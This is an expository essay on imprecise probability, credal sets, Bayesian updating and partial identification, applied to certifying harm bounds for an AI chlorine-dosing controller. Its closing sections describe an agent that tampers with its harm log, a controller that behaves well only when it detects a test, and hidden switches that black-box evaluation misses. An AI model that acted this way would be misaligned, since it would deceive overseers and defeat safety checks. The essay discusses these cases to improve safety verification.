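| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the implementation | A controller trained on old logs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that imitates the plant |
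| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made | A generator that has to give the engineers' own models a reasonable probability |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The nominal, meter and sensor models, after an audit |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A proof from physics that the water cannot contain more chlorine than entered it |
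| 5 | None; the specification is proved over all possible worlds | A proof that the software never requests more than 200 grams per hour, whatever readings it receives |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model. At Level 0 the assumptions are hidden, whereas a Level 5 proof needs no assumptions about the surroundings, so no mistake about the plant can invalidate it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not what those outputs cause. The Level 5 proof in the table therefore covers only the dose that the software requests. Whether 200 grams per hour is harmful depends on the pump and the water flow, so any proof about the water itself needs a world model.

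A single system can use different levels for different parts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might model sensors at Level 5, but they don't expect anyone to model social phenomena that rigorously. The limiter example nearly reverses this. Its proof covers anything the operator might do to the dose, but the sensor needs a failure rate because the possible worlds include some in which it fails every day. Level 5 seems to suit the sensor's software better than its hardware, and it works for people only where a physical barrier makes their behaviour irrelevant.

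### What is not on the list

A proof that no outcome on the list is harmful can be called an *exclusion proof*. It can be relied on only if the list includes every outcome that could occur. In de Cooman and Zaffalon's account, setting $P(B) = 1$ means being practically certain that the outcome lies in $B$, enough to bet on it at any odds. The engineers who claimed to know nothing about the operator were therefore entirely certain about the limiter, because they had assumed that it always works when the sensor does.

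They could weaken that certainty in two ways. They could add the missing outcome to the list, such as a limiter valve that has seized in the open position. If they allow it any probability, the bound rises from one in a million to one. Or they could give a small weight $\delta$ to everything not on the list. The contamination formula then gives a bound of roughly one in a million plus $\delta$, and the plant passes only if $\delta$ is at most 0.000099 per day. To meet that limit, engineers have to be more than 99.99 percent sure each day that the list leaves nothing out, which is far from complete ignorance.

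Computer security shows how such lists fail. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof about a program might assume that memory keeps its contents until the program changes them, but an attacker can also change them by physically disturbing the memory. Every distribution in the model gives that event probability zero, so the theorem remains true but does not apply to the machine. *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) makes the general point that hardware is physical and that the formal model used to verify it does not constrain attackers.

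*Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) notes that formal models of software also leave gaps in practice. One response is to build the model from the device instead of from its design. *Bridging the Gap* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio, 2024) does this for Sancus, a security architecture for embedded devices. Its method extracts a model of the real system's behaviour by interacting with it, then analyses the model for attacks of the kind that the analyst specified. If it finds none, it gives a guarantee that is only probabilistic, because observation cannot show that the device has no other behaviours.

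Exclusion proofs can nevertheless hold up well. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme that Dalrymple planned, cites a project of the US defence research agency DARPA in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 version of the programme's thesis. Ammann reports that formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. So a carefully drawn list can survive attempts to find what it omits, though this does not prove it complete. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and the assumptions around them as AI systems take over the search for proofs, and wants people to audit both. Verifying code against models of the hardware is still one of the programme's goals.

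Engineers can also extend the proof to some of the assumptions behind the list. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a plan to build systems from simple hardware components, each with a proof based on physics and a protocol guaranteed to reveal tampering. They also suggest writing the limits of the world model into the safety specification, so that the verifier has to prove that the system stays within the conditions where the underlying physical theories are known to be accurate. For conditions that nobody can prove in advance, their plan includes monitors that compare incoming data with the model while the system runs.

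At the waterworks, the first exclusion proof depended on at least 100 cubic metres of water flowing past the pump every hour. The engineers could install a second flow meter that stops the pump whenever the flow drops below that level. They would no longer have to assume that low flow never happens, but the meter could fail. If low flow is possible on any day and the meter fails with a probability of one in 100,000 per day, the upper probability of an overdose rises from zero to one in 100,000. That is still a tenth of the limit, and it depends on a failure rate that the engineers can test.

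## Can evidence narrow a set that starts out wide?

The bounds so far come from credal sets that the engineers drew up once and then left alone. A running plant also produces records, and a long run of days without an overdose should count against the more dangerous models. The standard way to use such a record is *generalised Bayes updating*, in which the engineers apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set and keep all the results. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, define the updated upper probability of an event $A$ after evidence $B$ as

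$$\overline{P}(A \mid B) = \sup_{P \in C} \frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(B)},$$

and the updated lower probability is the infimum of the same ratio.

### A million to one

Suppose only two hypotheses about the waterworks remain. Either the plant is safe and the nominal model is true, or it is dangerous and the sensor model is true. A day without an overdose has a probability of 0.999999 if the plant is safe and 0.98 if it is dangerous, so each such day slightly favours safety. If the days are independent, 684 of them in a row favour safety by about a million to one.

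An engineer who gave danger a prior probability of $p$ now gives it a posterior probability of

$$\frac{p}{p + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)}.$$

If the engineers cannot agree on $p$ and let it range from 0.01 to 0.99, the highest posterior comes from 0.99 and is about 0.000099, or one in ten thousand. The upper probability of an overdose tomorrow is then about three in a million, so the plant passes because the evidence outweighs even this wide disagreement about $p$.

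Evidence cannot narrow the set if $p$ may take every value strictly between 0 and 1. However strong the evidence is, the set contains a prior extreme enough to outweigh it.

| Highest prior probability of danger | Highest posterior probability of danger | Upper probability of an overdose tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.000099 | 0.000003 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |
| 0.999999 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
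| 0.999999999 | 0.999 | 0.02 |
| No bound below one | 1 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the record has no effect on the upper probability, even though any engineer with a fixed $p$ below one would eventually become convinced that a plant with a clean record is safe. The closer $p$ is to one, the longer this takes, and no number of days is enough for every prior in the set. The upper probability on a given day is the supremum over all of these priors.

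The problem also arises with more than two hypotheses. The statistician Peter Walley showed in 1991 that vacuous prior beliefs lead to vacuous posterior beliefs whatever the type and amount of data (reported in Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009, *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*). Gong and Meng prove a version of this. Suppose the upper probability of danger is one and every distribution in the set gives the evidence a probability of at least some positive $b$. For any small positive $\delta$, some distribution gives safety a probability of at most $\delta$. Under that distribution, safety and the evidence together also have a probability of at most $\delta$, so the probability of safety given the evidence is at most $\delta/b$. Since $\delta$ can be as small as we like, the upper probability of danger given the evidence is still one.

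The argument works only if $b$ is positive. If the dangerous hypothesis were that the plant overdoses every day, one clean day would refute it, and the posterior probability of danger would be zero for every $p$ below one. Evidence can therefore move even an extreme prior if the favoured hypothesis makes that evidence impossible.

### Near-ignorance

One reason to start with such an extreme set, even though a single moderate prior would learn, is that a common choice of prior depends on how the engineers divide up the outcomes. That prior gives every possible outcome the same probability, so an overdose gets one half if they distinguish only overdoses from all other days, but one third if they distinguish overdoses, underdoses and correct doses. Piatti and colleagues follow Walley in holding that a model of ignorance should favour no outcome over another, and that the probability of an event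 should not depend on how finely someone has divided up the alternatives. Walley proved that only the vacuous model satisfies both principles without inconsistency.

He also suggested a compromise. A *near-ignorance prior* is a set of priors that gives vacuous predictions about chosen events before any data arrive, but does not contain every prior. The best-known example is the imprecise Dirichlet model. For the waterworks, let $\theta$ be the unknown chance of an overdose on any given day. The model then contains every beta distribution over $\theta$ with a fixed strength $s$ and any mean strictly between 0 and 1. The mean is the probability of an overdose tomorrow, so before any data the upper probability is one and the lower is zero. After $m$ overdoses in $n$ days, Bayes' rule gives an upper probability of

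$$\frac{m+s}{n+s}.$$

With $s = 1$, one clean day lowers the bound from 1 to 1/2, and 684 clean days lower it to 1/685, or about 0.0015. The evidence does narrow the set, but the bound is still too high for the plant to pass.

A clean day can narrow the set because it is impossible when $\theta = 1$ and has almost no probability when $\theta$ is near one, which is where the priors that made the upper probability equal to one are concentrated. The fixed strength $s$ also matters because it excludes priors that put all their weight just below one.

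### A detector that can miss an overdose

These calculations assume that the engineers know which days had an overdose, but in practice they know only which days a detector raised an alarm. Piatti and colleagues prove that this difference can prevent learning altogether.

Let $f$ be any continuous function of $\theta$ whose upper expectation over a near-ignorance prior equals its maximum. If the likelihood (the probability of the observed data as a function of $\theta$) is continuous and strictly positive for every $\theta$, then the upper expectation after the data still equals the maximum. The same holds for the lower expectation and the minimum. When $f$ is $\theta$ itself, its expected value is the probability of an overdose tomorrow, so the upper probability of an overdose remains one.

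The proof uses a sequence of priors from the set that are increasingly concentrated around the point where $f$ is largest. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood and rescales the result. The likelihood stays above some positive number near that point and has a finite maximum elsewhere, so the data can reduce the weight near the point, relative to the weight elsewhere, only by a limited factor. If the prior is concentrated enough, the posterior still puts almost all its weight near the point.

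Their main example is a medical test. Researchers want to know what proportion of a population has a disease, but they see only test results, and the test sometimes gives a positive result for a healthy person or a negative one for a sick person. The waterworks detector works the same way. Suppose it misses an overdose with probability $b$ and raises a false alarm on a clean day with probability $a$. The probability of a silent day is

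$$P(\text{silent} \mid \theta) = b\,\theta + (1-a)(1-\theta).$$

At $\theta = 1$ this equals $b$. If the detector is perfect, $b$ is zero, and one silent day rules out a plant that overdoses every day. If $b$ is one in a thousand, 684 silent days have a probability of $10^{-2052}$ at such a plant. Because this probability is still positive, the plant is not ruled out, and the upper probability of an overdose tomorrow remains one.

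The size of the error makes no difference. When $s = 1$, one silent day from a perfect detector lowers the bound to one half, but if the detector misses even one overdose in a billion, the bound stays at one. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2007), in *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, had already concluded that any imperfection, however small, has this effect. With a single ordinary prior, a statistician can safely ignore such tiny errors. With a near-ignorance prior, Piatti and colleagues advise judging the error against how weak the prior beliefs are, and they are so weak that any error matters.

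For the imprecise Dirichlet model, they also give the exact conditions under which learning is possible, which are less strict than the general theorem suggests. The upper probability of an overdose falls below one if and only if the engineers have seen at least one reading that is impossible on a day with an overdose. A detector that goes off every other day for no reason can therefore still lower the bound, provided that it never stays silent during an overdose. False alarms matter only for the lower probability, which rises above zero when the engineers see a reading that is possible only during an overdose.

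So the engineers could avoid the theorem's result by proving that the detector never misses. That exclusion proof would depend on the same kind of list as the one for the dosing pump. If they allow any chance at all that a wire has come loose, the bound returns to one.

Another idea is to predict alarms instead of overdoses, since the engineers can observe alarms directly. Piatti and colleagues examine this and find that it does not help:

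- If the engineers take into account that the alarm rate must lie between $a$ and $1-b$, the likelihood is positive over that whole range, and they cannot learn about the alarm rate either.
- If they ignore those limits and convert the predicted alarm rate into an overdose rate afterwards, they can get nonsense. With $a$ and $b$ both at one in a thousand, 684 silent days and $s = 1$, the lowest predicted alarm rate is zero, which converts into an overdose probability of about minus one in a thousand.
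- If they treat every alarm as an overdose and every silent day as a clean one, they get sensible numbers from an assumption that they know to be false.

Most people who apply the imprecise Dirichlet model do the last of these. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that it has given useful results in several applications, and they leave the conflict between their theorem and this practice as an open problem. The practice is hard to defend for a harm certificate, because it ignores missed overdoses, which are the events the certificate is about.

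### When evidence widens the interval

Evidence can also make matters worse. Let $X$ be the flip of a fair coin and $Y$ an independent flip of a second coin whose bias is completely unknown. The probability that $X$ is heads is exactly one half. Now someone who has seen both coins reports that they match. If the second coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(X = \text{heads} \mid X = Y) = \frac{\tfrac12\theta}{\tfrac12\theta + \tfrac12(1-\theta)} = \theta.$$

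Since $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability that the fair coin landed heads. If the report had been that the coins differ, that probability would have been $1-\theta$, which covers the same range. Either report therefore makes a probability that started at exactly one half vacuous.

This is *dilation*. Gong and Meng define it as a case where the updated interval for an event contains the original interval and is wider, whatever the evidence turns out to be. They credit I. J. Good with pointing it out in 1974. Their version of the example, taken from Andrew Gelman, has a fair coin and a fight between a boxer and a wrestler, and does not specify whether the coin and the fight are related.

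Something similar can happen at the waterworks. Take the plant with the limiter, where the probability of an overdose is known to be one in a million, and suppose that an engineer finds an old warning lamp on the wall. The lamp shows the truth with probability $r$, whether or not there is an overdose, but nobody knows $r$. The lamp might even be wired backwards. If it is dark, the probability of an overdose is

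$$\frac{0.000001\,(1-r)}{0.000001\,(1-r) + 0.999999\,r},$$

which is zero for a perfect lamp and one for a lamp that is always wrong. If the lamp is lit, the range is again from zero to one. Before the engineer looked, the plant passed by a factor of a hundred. Once she has looked, the bound is one whatever she saw.

The engineer could prevent this by showing only that the lamp is right at least half the time. A dark lamp could then never raise the bound above one in a million. A lit lamp could still raise it to one, but in that case the lamp might be working perfectly and the overdose might be real.

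### Is dilation a defect?

With a single prior, free information never makes a decision worse on average, so generalised Bayes updating seems broken when it gives engineers a reason not to look at a lamp. Its defenders have several replies.

Under any single distribution in the set, the probabilities after each possible report average out to the original probability. If the second coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the fair coin's probability of heads becomes 0.9 after a report that the coins match and 0.1 after a report that they don't. The two reports are equally likely, so the average is still one half. The interval is wide after either report because its two ends come from different biases of the second coin. Gong and Meng make the same point about a well-known puzzle with three prisoners, one of whom will be pardoned at random. Prisoner A asks the guard to name another prisoner who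 will not be pardoned, and the guard names B. If A is the one to be pardoned, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows which he prefers. A's chance of a pardon was one third, and it is now somewhere between zero and one half. The range would be the same if the guard had named C, but A's chance reaches one half after hearing "B" only if the guard always names B when he has a choice, and after hearing "C" only if he always names C.

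Another reply is that the alternatives are worse. *Dempster's rule*, an older way of updating sets of probabilities, divides the highest probability of the event and the evidence together by the highest probability of the evidence. Whichever name the guard gives, Dempster's rule raises A's chance to exactly one half, and a competitor called the geometric rule lowers it to zero. Someone who bets according to either rule would accept bets before and after the guard's answer that together lose money for certain. Gong and Meng prove that this *sure loss* cannot happen under generalised Bayes updating. Dempster's rule can learn from a vacuous prior, which generalised Bayes updating cannot, but none of the three rules both learns from one and avoids sure loss.

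A more direct objection to the other two rules is that they can give a harm bound that is not sound relative to the credal set. The generalised Bayes interval always contains their intervals, and its upper end is the highest probability of harm that any distribution in the set gives after the evidence. If another rule reports a lower upper end, some distribution that the engineers have not excluded gives a probability of harm above it.

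A third reply concerns what the report means. In the version with the boxer, a witness says that the coin and the fight had matching results. If he only saw both results, nobody knows how the two are related, and Gong and Meng think a wide interval makes sense. If he knows that the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance of winning is one half. That knowledge changes the model instead of adding another observation within it. An electrician who traces the lamp's wiring gives the engineers the same kind of knowledge.

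For Gong and Meng, whether dilation is harmful depends on what the interval is for. If it states the prices at which someone would bet, a wider interval only means declining more bets. If it is supposed to narrow toward a true probability, they agree that an interval certain to widen is counterproductive. A harm certificate is closer to the second case, so when the bound rises to one, the engineers can no longer certify the risk on the particular days when the lamp is dark. A certificate for the plant's long-run rate remains correct, because the lamp has no effect on the water and overdoses still occur on one day in a million.

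### Keeping priors away from certainty

Piatti and colleagues argue that learning fails because the set includes extreme priors, which come arbitrarily close to certainty. In preliminary experiments, they found that learning becomes possible when every prior must stay some minimum distance from certainty, however small.

Narrowing a wide set takes little data. In the example with two hypotheses, the plant passes after 684 clean days as long as no prior probability of danger is above about 0.9998. Doubling the highest prior odds of danger adds only about 34 clean days. Even if the highest prior probability were $1 - 10^{-12}$, the plant would pass after 1,631 clean days, or about four and a half years.

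Justifying the limit is harder. Piatti and colleagues call the restriction arbitrary and regard justifying it as the main problem with this approach. The waterworks engineers may be able to solve it. If inspectors had found dirty sensors in one similar plant out of five, nobody would need to take seriously a prior of 0.9998 for this one. But the limit then rests on the inspections, and the engineers have to defend the claim that their plant resembles the others. Without such records, the limit is a judgement about how certain a reasonable person could have been, and the final bound depends on it. In the table above, moving the limit from 0.99 to 0.9999 turns a pass into a fail on the same evidence.

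The remedy also works only when the data favour one hypothesis over the other. If the record is equally probable under both, every posterior equals its prior, and a limit of 0.99 stays at 0.99 however many days pass.

### Discarding hypotheses that fit badly

Generalised Bayes updating never removes anything from the set, no matter how badly it predicted the record. The engineers could add a step that does. The *relative likelihood* of a hypothesis $\theta$ after data $y$ compares how well it predicted the data with how well the best available hypothesis did:

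$$\eta(y,\theta) = \frac{P_\theta(y)}{\sup_t P_t(y)}.$$

A *relative-likelihood cut* discards every hypothesis for which this ratio is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05. After 684 clean days, the dangerous hypothesis has a relative likelihood of about one in a million, so the engineers drop it. The upper probability of an overdose then falls to the nominal one in a million, and nobody has to justify a prior.

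The engineers can also apply the cut to the priors. If a prior gives danger a probability of $p$, the probability it gives the record is about $1-p$ times the highest that any prior gives, so a threshold of 0.05 removes every prior with $p$ above roughly 0.95. Among the remaining priors, the highest posterior probability of danger is about 0.00002. The limit on the priors that Piatti and colleagues found hard to justify then comes from the data.

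But the discarded hypothesis may be true. With a threshold of 0.05, the engineers would drop the dangerous hypothesis after 149 days without an overdose. About one dangerous plant in twenty would get through those 149 days by chance and be certified as having a risk of one in a million, when its true risk was 0.02 per day.

The chance of discarding the true hypothesis at a single, pre-arranged check is never more than the threshold when there are only two hypotheses, but it can be far higher when there are many. This is because the best-fitting hypothesis fits partly by chance, and a richer family offers more ways to fit by chance. In a large sample from a well-behaved model with ten unknown parameters, standard theory implies that discarding values with a relative likelihood below 0.05 would discard the true ones about 82 percent of the time.

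### Error rates in place of updated beliefs

The statistician Ryan Martin starts from the same ratio but corrects for this effect. Martin (2023), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework*, gives each hypothesis the number

$$\pi_y(\theta) = P_\theta\{\eta(Y,\theta) \le \eta(y,\theta)\},$$

where $Y$ stands for the data that might have occurred. It is the probability, if $\theta$ were true, of data that fit $\theta$ at least as badly as the actual data do. Statisticians know this as the p-value of a likelihood-ratio test. The upper probability of any broader claim is the highest such number among the hypotheses that satisfy it. In the case with ten parameters, the true values now receive a number of 0.05 or less at most five percent of the time.

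A procedure that turns data into upper and lower probabilities in this way is an *inferential model*. This one starts from a vacuous prior. Martin (2022), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results*, argues that having no prior information means that no prior can be ruled out, so the classical statistician, who uses no prior, is in effect considering all of them. He then requires *validity*, which means that if a claim is true, the probability that its upper probability is $\alpha$ or less must be at most $\alpha$. He reports a theorem by Balch and colleagues that no method that outputs a single ordinary probability distribution can be valid for all claims when the prior is vacuous, which rules out using a single "uninformative" prior. Generalised Bayes updating is valid, but Martin notes that for a large credal set its upper probabilities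 can be too close to one to be useful.

The detector example shows how much Martin's approach gains. Suppose the detector misses one overdose in a thousand and raises a false alarm on one clean day in a thousand. In his model, the upper probability that the plant overdoses every day is 0.001 after a single silent day. Under the near-ignorance prior, the upper probability of an overdose tomorrow would be one after any number of silent days.

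One drawback is that the result depends on data that never occurred. Two engineers with identical logs can get different results if one planned to watch the plant for a fixed period and the other planned to stop at a certain number of alarms. Many statisticians hold that only the relative likelihood of the actual data should count. Martin rejects this as a default, arguing that an analyst who knows the stopping rule should not have to accept a less informative answer that holds for every possible rule.

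An error rate describes the method before the data arrive, which is a more serious limitation for a safety certificate. In the example with two hypotheses and 684 days, the upper probability of danger is about one in a million. If the plant is dangerous, the chance that it passes and then overdoses the next day is therefore about one in a million times 0.02, or two in a hundred million. But once a dangerous plant has passed, the people who drink its water still face a risk of 0.02 per day.

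The error rate also doesn't determine how many of the plants that pass are dangerous. Suppose a regulator tests a thousand plants with a method that passes a dangerous plant five percent of the time. If all thousand are dangerous, about fifty will pass, and all of those will be dangerous even though the method worked as specified. To conclude that most plants that pass are safe, the regulator needs to know something about how common dangerous plants were before testing, and a vacuous set leaves out that prior information.

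## Which doubts about harm does testing leave untouched?

Suppose the chlorine controller has a fault that shows only when the river floods, and the engineers have ten years of records, all from dry weather. Those records are equally probable with or without the fault, so neither Bayes' rule nor a relative-likelihood cut can distinguish the two cases, however many more dry years the engineers record.

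Economists call this a failure of *identification*, as distinct from *statistical imprecision*, which is the doubt that comes from a limited sample. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with formalising the distinction in 1949. Koopmans supposed that researchers already knew the full probability distribution of their observations, which no finite sample could give them, and asked what they still could not work out. A larger sample reduces statistical imprecision, but, as Molinari (2020) explains in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, an identification problem improves only with data of a different and better kind. At the waterworks, that would mean records from floods.

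Data can also settle a question in part. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity *partially identified* if the distribution of the observed data is compatible with more than one value of it. The probability of harm is often partially identified. The distributions that would fit unlimited data equally well form a credal set that more testing of the same kind cannot shrink. The upper probability of harm over that set is the lowest bound that such testing alone could support.

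### The situations that nobody tested

Suppose the engineers' tests represent 95 percent of the situations that the controller will meet, in the sense that an overdose is as likely in the test as in the real situation. Suppose also that they have tested so much that they know this probability to be one in a million per day. The law of total probability then gives

$$P(H) = 0.95 \times 0.000001 + 0.05 \times P(H \mid \text{untested situation}).$$

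The tests contain no information about the last term, so without an assumption it can be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of an overdose therefore lies between 0.00000095 and 0.05000095, and the upper bound is about 500 times the acceptable limit.

Manski derived this kind of interval in 1989 for studies with missing outcomes. In one example, interviewers went back to a group of homeless people after six months to ask whether they had a home, but could not find some of them. The interval for the share with a home is exactly as wide as the share of people missing, because anywhere from none to all of the missing people might have found one.

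Real tests are finite, so a certificate has to allow for both kinds of doubt. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) does this for rules that assign reviewers to scientific papers. Its method fills in each unobserved outcome with the lowest and then the highest possible value, and widens the resulting interval by a margin for sampling error. At the waterworks, if that margin were 0.003 after a thousand tests and 0.000003 after a million, the bound would fall from about 0.053 to about 0.050, and more tests could never bring it below 0.05.

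Better coverage could bring the bound within the limit. If the tests represent a share $c$ of situations, the bound is $0.000001c + (1-c)$, which meets the limit of one in ten thousand only if $c$ is at least about 99.99 percent. The controller could then meet an untested situation on at most about one day in 28 years, so one day of flooding per decade would be too many.

The share $c$ needs its own evidence. Manski's interviewers could count the people they had failed to find, but the engineers can count untested situations only if they recognise them. An engineer who has never thought of a delivery of strong chlorine will count the day it arrives as an ordinary day. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example from AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

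### The effect of a treatment

Manski's 1990 bounds concern the effect of a treatment, where half the relevant outcomes are always missing. For example, if a patient has surgery, we never observe how she would have done without it.

Suppose the water company wants to know whether the AI controller keeps chlorine within its target range better than dosing by hand does. The controller ran on 60 percent of past days, and the chlorine left the range on 10 percent of those. Operators dosed by hand on the other 40 percent, and the chlorine left the range on 30 percent of those. The controller looks better by 20 percentage points, but the operators may have switched it on only when the river was calm.

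If the controller had run every day, the share of days out of range would have been $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ plus an unknown contribution of up to 0.4 from the days on which operators dosed by hand. If they had dosed by hand every day, it would have been $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$ plus up to 0.6. The effect of the controller is the first share minus the second, so it lies between

$$0.06 - 0.72 = -0.66 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.46 - 0.12 = 0.34.$$

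This interval has a width of one, as it would for any records. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives this width for any yes-or-no treatment and outcome. The uncertainty about the controller is as wide as the share of days without it, and the uncertainty about hand dosing is as wide as the share of days with the controller, so the two widths add up to one. Before seeing any data, the company knew only that the effect was between −1 and 1, so the records halve the range. But Molinari shows that the interval always includes zero, so without assumptions, no quantity of such records can establish whether the controller helps or hurts.

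If the company had tossed a coin each morning to decide who dosed, and everyone had followed the result, calm days would have been equally common in both groups. The missing outcomes would then resemble the observed ones, and with the same percentages the effect would be −0.2. The coin toss makes the two groups of days comparable without adding any days to the record. Manski thinks an ideal randomised experiment may be the only case where scientists agree that missing outcomes resemble observed ones. He adds that such experiments have no special advantage for applying results elsewhere, so a coin-toss trial in dry weather would leave us as uncertain about floods as before.

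The interval can also show that a simulator is wrong, a use that *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) develops for computer models of real systems. If a simulator of the plant predicted that chlorine would leave the range on half of all days under the AI controller, the company could reject it, because the upper bound from the records is 0.46. Simulators that predicted 0.1 or 0.4 would both pass.

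### What an assumption buys

To get a narrower interval from the same data, the engineers have to make assumptions. Manski introduced the "law of decreasing credibility" in 2003: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." He recommends starting with no assumptions and adding them one at a time, so readers can see how much each contributes.

For the untested 5 percent of situations, each assumption amounts to a cap on the probability of an overdose there:

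| Assumption about the untested situations | Highest probability of an overdose there | Overall bound | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.05 | no |
| At most one overdose in ten such days | 0.1 | 0.005 | no |
| At most one in 505 | 0.00198 | 0.0001 | just |
| No worse than a stress test | 0.0005 | 0.000026 | yes |
| Same as in the tested situations | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | yes |

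The last row is the usual assumption, that what is missing resembles what is observed. The plant can meet the limit under a much weaker assumption. The overall bound would still meet it if an overdose were almost 2,000 times as likely in the untested situations as in the tested ones. Someone might defend the usual assumption as the simplest hypothesis, but Manski knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

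The stress test in the fourth row relies on *monotonicity*, the assumption that increasing an input moves the outcome in only one direction, if at all. Suppose the untested days are floods, and the engineers test the controller with water murkier than any of these floods would bring and find an overdose probability of 0.0005. If murkier water never makes an overdose less likely, the probability is at most 0.0005 for all the floods. Molinari points out that monotonicity can give informative bounds even for a treatment that nobody in the data received, and the floods are similarly missing from the engineers' data.

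The cap does not apply to floods murkier than the test. If one flood day in fifty is that murky, 0.1 percent of all days have no cap, and those days alone add 0.001 to the bound. The assumption could also be false within the tested range. Very murky water might trip an alarm that shuts off the pump, while a moderate flood only makes the sensor read low. The extreme test would then be safer than a moderate real flood.

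In the comparison with hand dosing, monotonicity could mean that the controller never takes the chlorine out of range on a day when an operator would have kept it in range. The interval for the controller's effect then runs from −0.66 to 0 instead of from −0.66 to 0.34. However, the company has assumed that the controller does no damage, and a safety regulator wanted to find out whether it does.

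*Smoothness* is the assumption that similar situations have similar risks. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses it to judge a new decision rule from the records of an old one, even where the old rule never made the choice the new one would make. Suppose the engineers have tested the plant with water up to 20 degrees, and the untested 5 percent of days are between 20 and 25 degrees. If each extra degree can raise the probability of an overdose by at most 0.0001, the cap is about 0.0005 and the plant passes. If each degree can raise it by 0.001, the cap is about 0.005, the overall bound is 0.00025 and the plant fails. Tests below 20 degrees cannot establish how fast the risk rises above 20, and both assumed rates would be wrong if a sensor stopped working at 22 degrees.

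The engineers can also combine data from several groups if they assume that the probability they want to estimate is the same in each. In Manski's example, three clinicians' records place their patients' probability of survival in the intervals [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If survival is equally likely for each clinician's patients, the true probability must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The first interval is the narrowest, but the other two give the same result without it. If the three intervals had not overlapped, the assumption would have been false.

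Suppose three waterworks use the same controller, and tests represent 95, 99 and 99.995 percent of their situations. If the probability of an overdose in tested situations is one in a million at each plant, the upper bounds calculated separately are about 0.05, 0.01 and 0.000051. If all three plants share the same true overall probability of an overdose, the smallest bound holds for all of them and they all pass. But the engineers could not refute this assumption from the records, because all three intervals include the values just above one in a million. The assumption is also most doubtful for the untested situations, where the engineers need it, since the plants may differ in how often they flood.

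The engineers can assume that the plants are similar without assuming that they are equal. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) replaces equality between groups with a maximum difference $c$. Increasing $c$ moves continuously from the result under strict equality to the no-assumption bounds. If the three plants' probabilities can differ by at most $c$, the bound for the other two becomes $0.000051 + c$. They pass if $c$ is at most 0.000049, so the engineers can ask whether they have evidence that the plants are that similar.

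### Harm that occurred and harm on record

So far we have taken the test results at face value. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes an identification failure that remains even after the engineers have tested every situation.

Two theories can agree about everything in the plant except the meaning of the word "harm". In one, harm means that an overdose occurred, and in the other, that the log recorded one. As long as the log works, it records every overdose and nothing else, so the data are equally probable under both theories. If the odds between them start even, they will still be even after a million days without an overdose, or after a hundred overdoses that the log recorded correctly.

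The data distinguish the two theories only when the log fails, and then they favour the wrong one. Suppose an overdose occurs but the log doesn't record it. The second theory, that harm is whatever the log records, describes the recording process that left out the entry. If the missing entry had a probability close to one under this theory, but one in a thousand under the first because the other readings pointed to an overdose, the odds shift towards the second theory by a factor of about a thousand.

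A system that relied on the second theory would predict no harm from an action that disabled the log and then overdosed the water. The paper describes the general case, in which an agent can tamper with its safeguards by bringing about rare states where the record shows no harm even though harm has occurred.

Here a wide credal set is useful. If it contains both theories, the upper probability of harm for disabling the log and overdosing the water is one, because the first theory predicts harm with certainty. The verifier therefore rejects the action whichever theory is right. The paper's own bound also takes the highest probability of harm over the theories that remain plausible. If the standard of plausibility is permissive enough, both theories very probably stay in the set as long as the recording has not failed. If tampering with the record also counts as harm under the first theory,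 the system can try to avoid the first act of tampering. But a log can fail without tampering, if a wire corrodes, for example, and after that the data may exclude the first theory from the set.

The engineers could have an outside laboratory test samples of the water. If the laboratory found an overdose that the log missed, the result would count against the theory that harm is whatever the log records. But a third theory, in which harm is an overdose that either the log or the laboratory records, would still fit all the data. Adding independent measurements therefore limits the problem to overdoses that all of them miss, but does not remove it.

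### Systems that can recognise a test

The 95 percent in the coverage calculation depends on the controller behaving in a test as it would in the same situation in use. A controller that could tell tests from use might behave differently. Suppose one controller always doses carefully, and another does so only when it detects signs of a test. Their test results are identical. If the engineers cannot exclude the second controller, the tests represent none of the situations in use, and the bound is one. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) makes the general point that different policies can be indistinguishable during evaluation and diverge in deployment.

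*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) studies tests that observe only a system's inputs and outputs. It considers a system with an internal switch that is rarely on during evaluation but often on in deployment. If the switch is on in one test in a million, there is a 99% chance that ten thousand tests will all miss it. Unlimited testing would eventually find this switch, so the problem is strictly one of statistical imprecision. Identification fails completely only if the switch is never on in a test, but an engineer with ten thousand tests could hardly tell the two cases apart.

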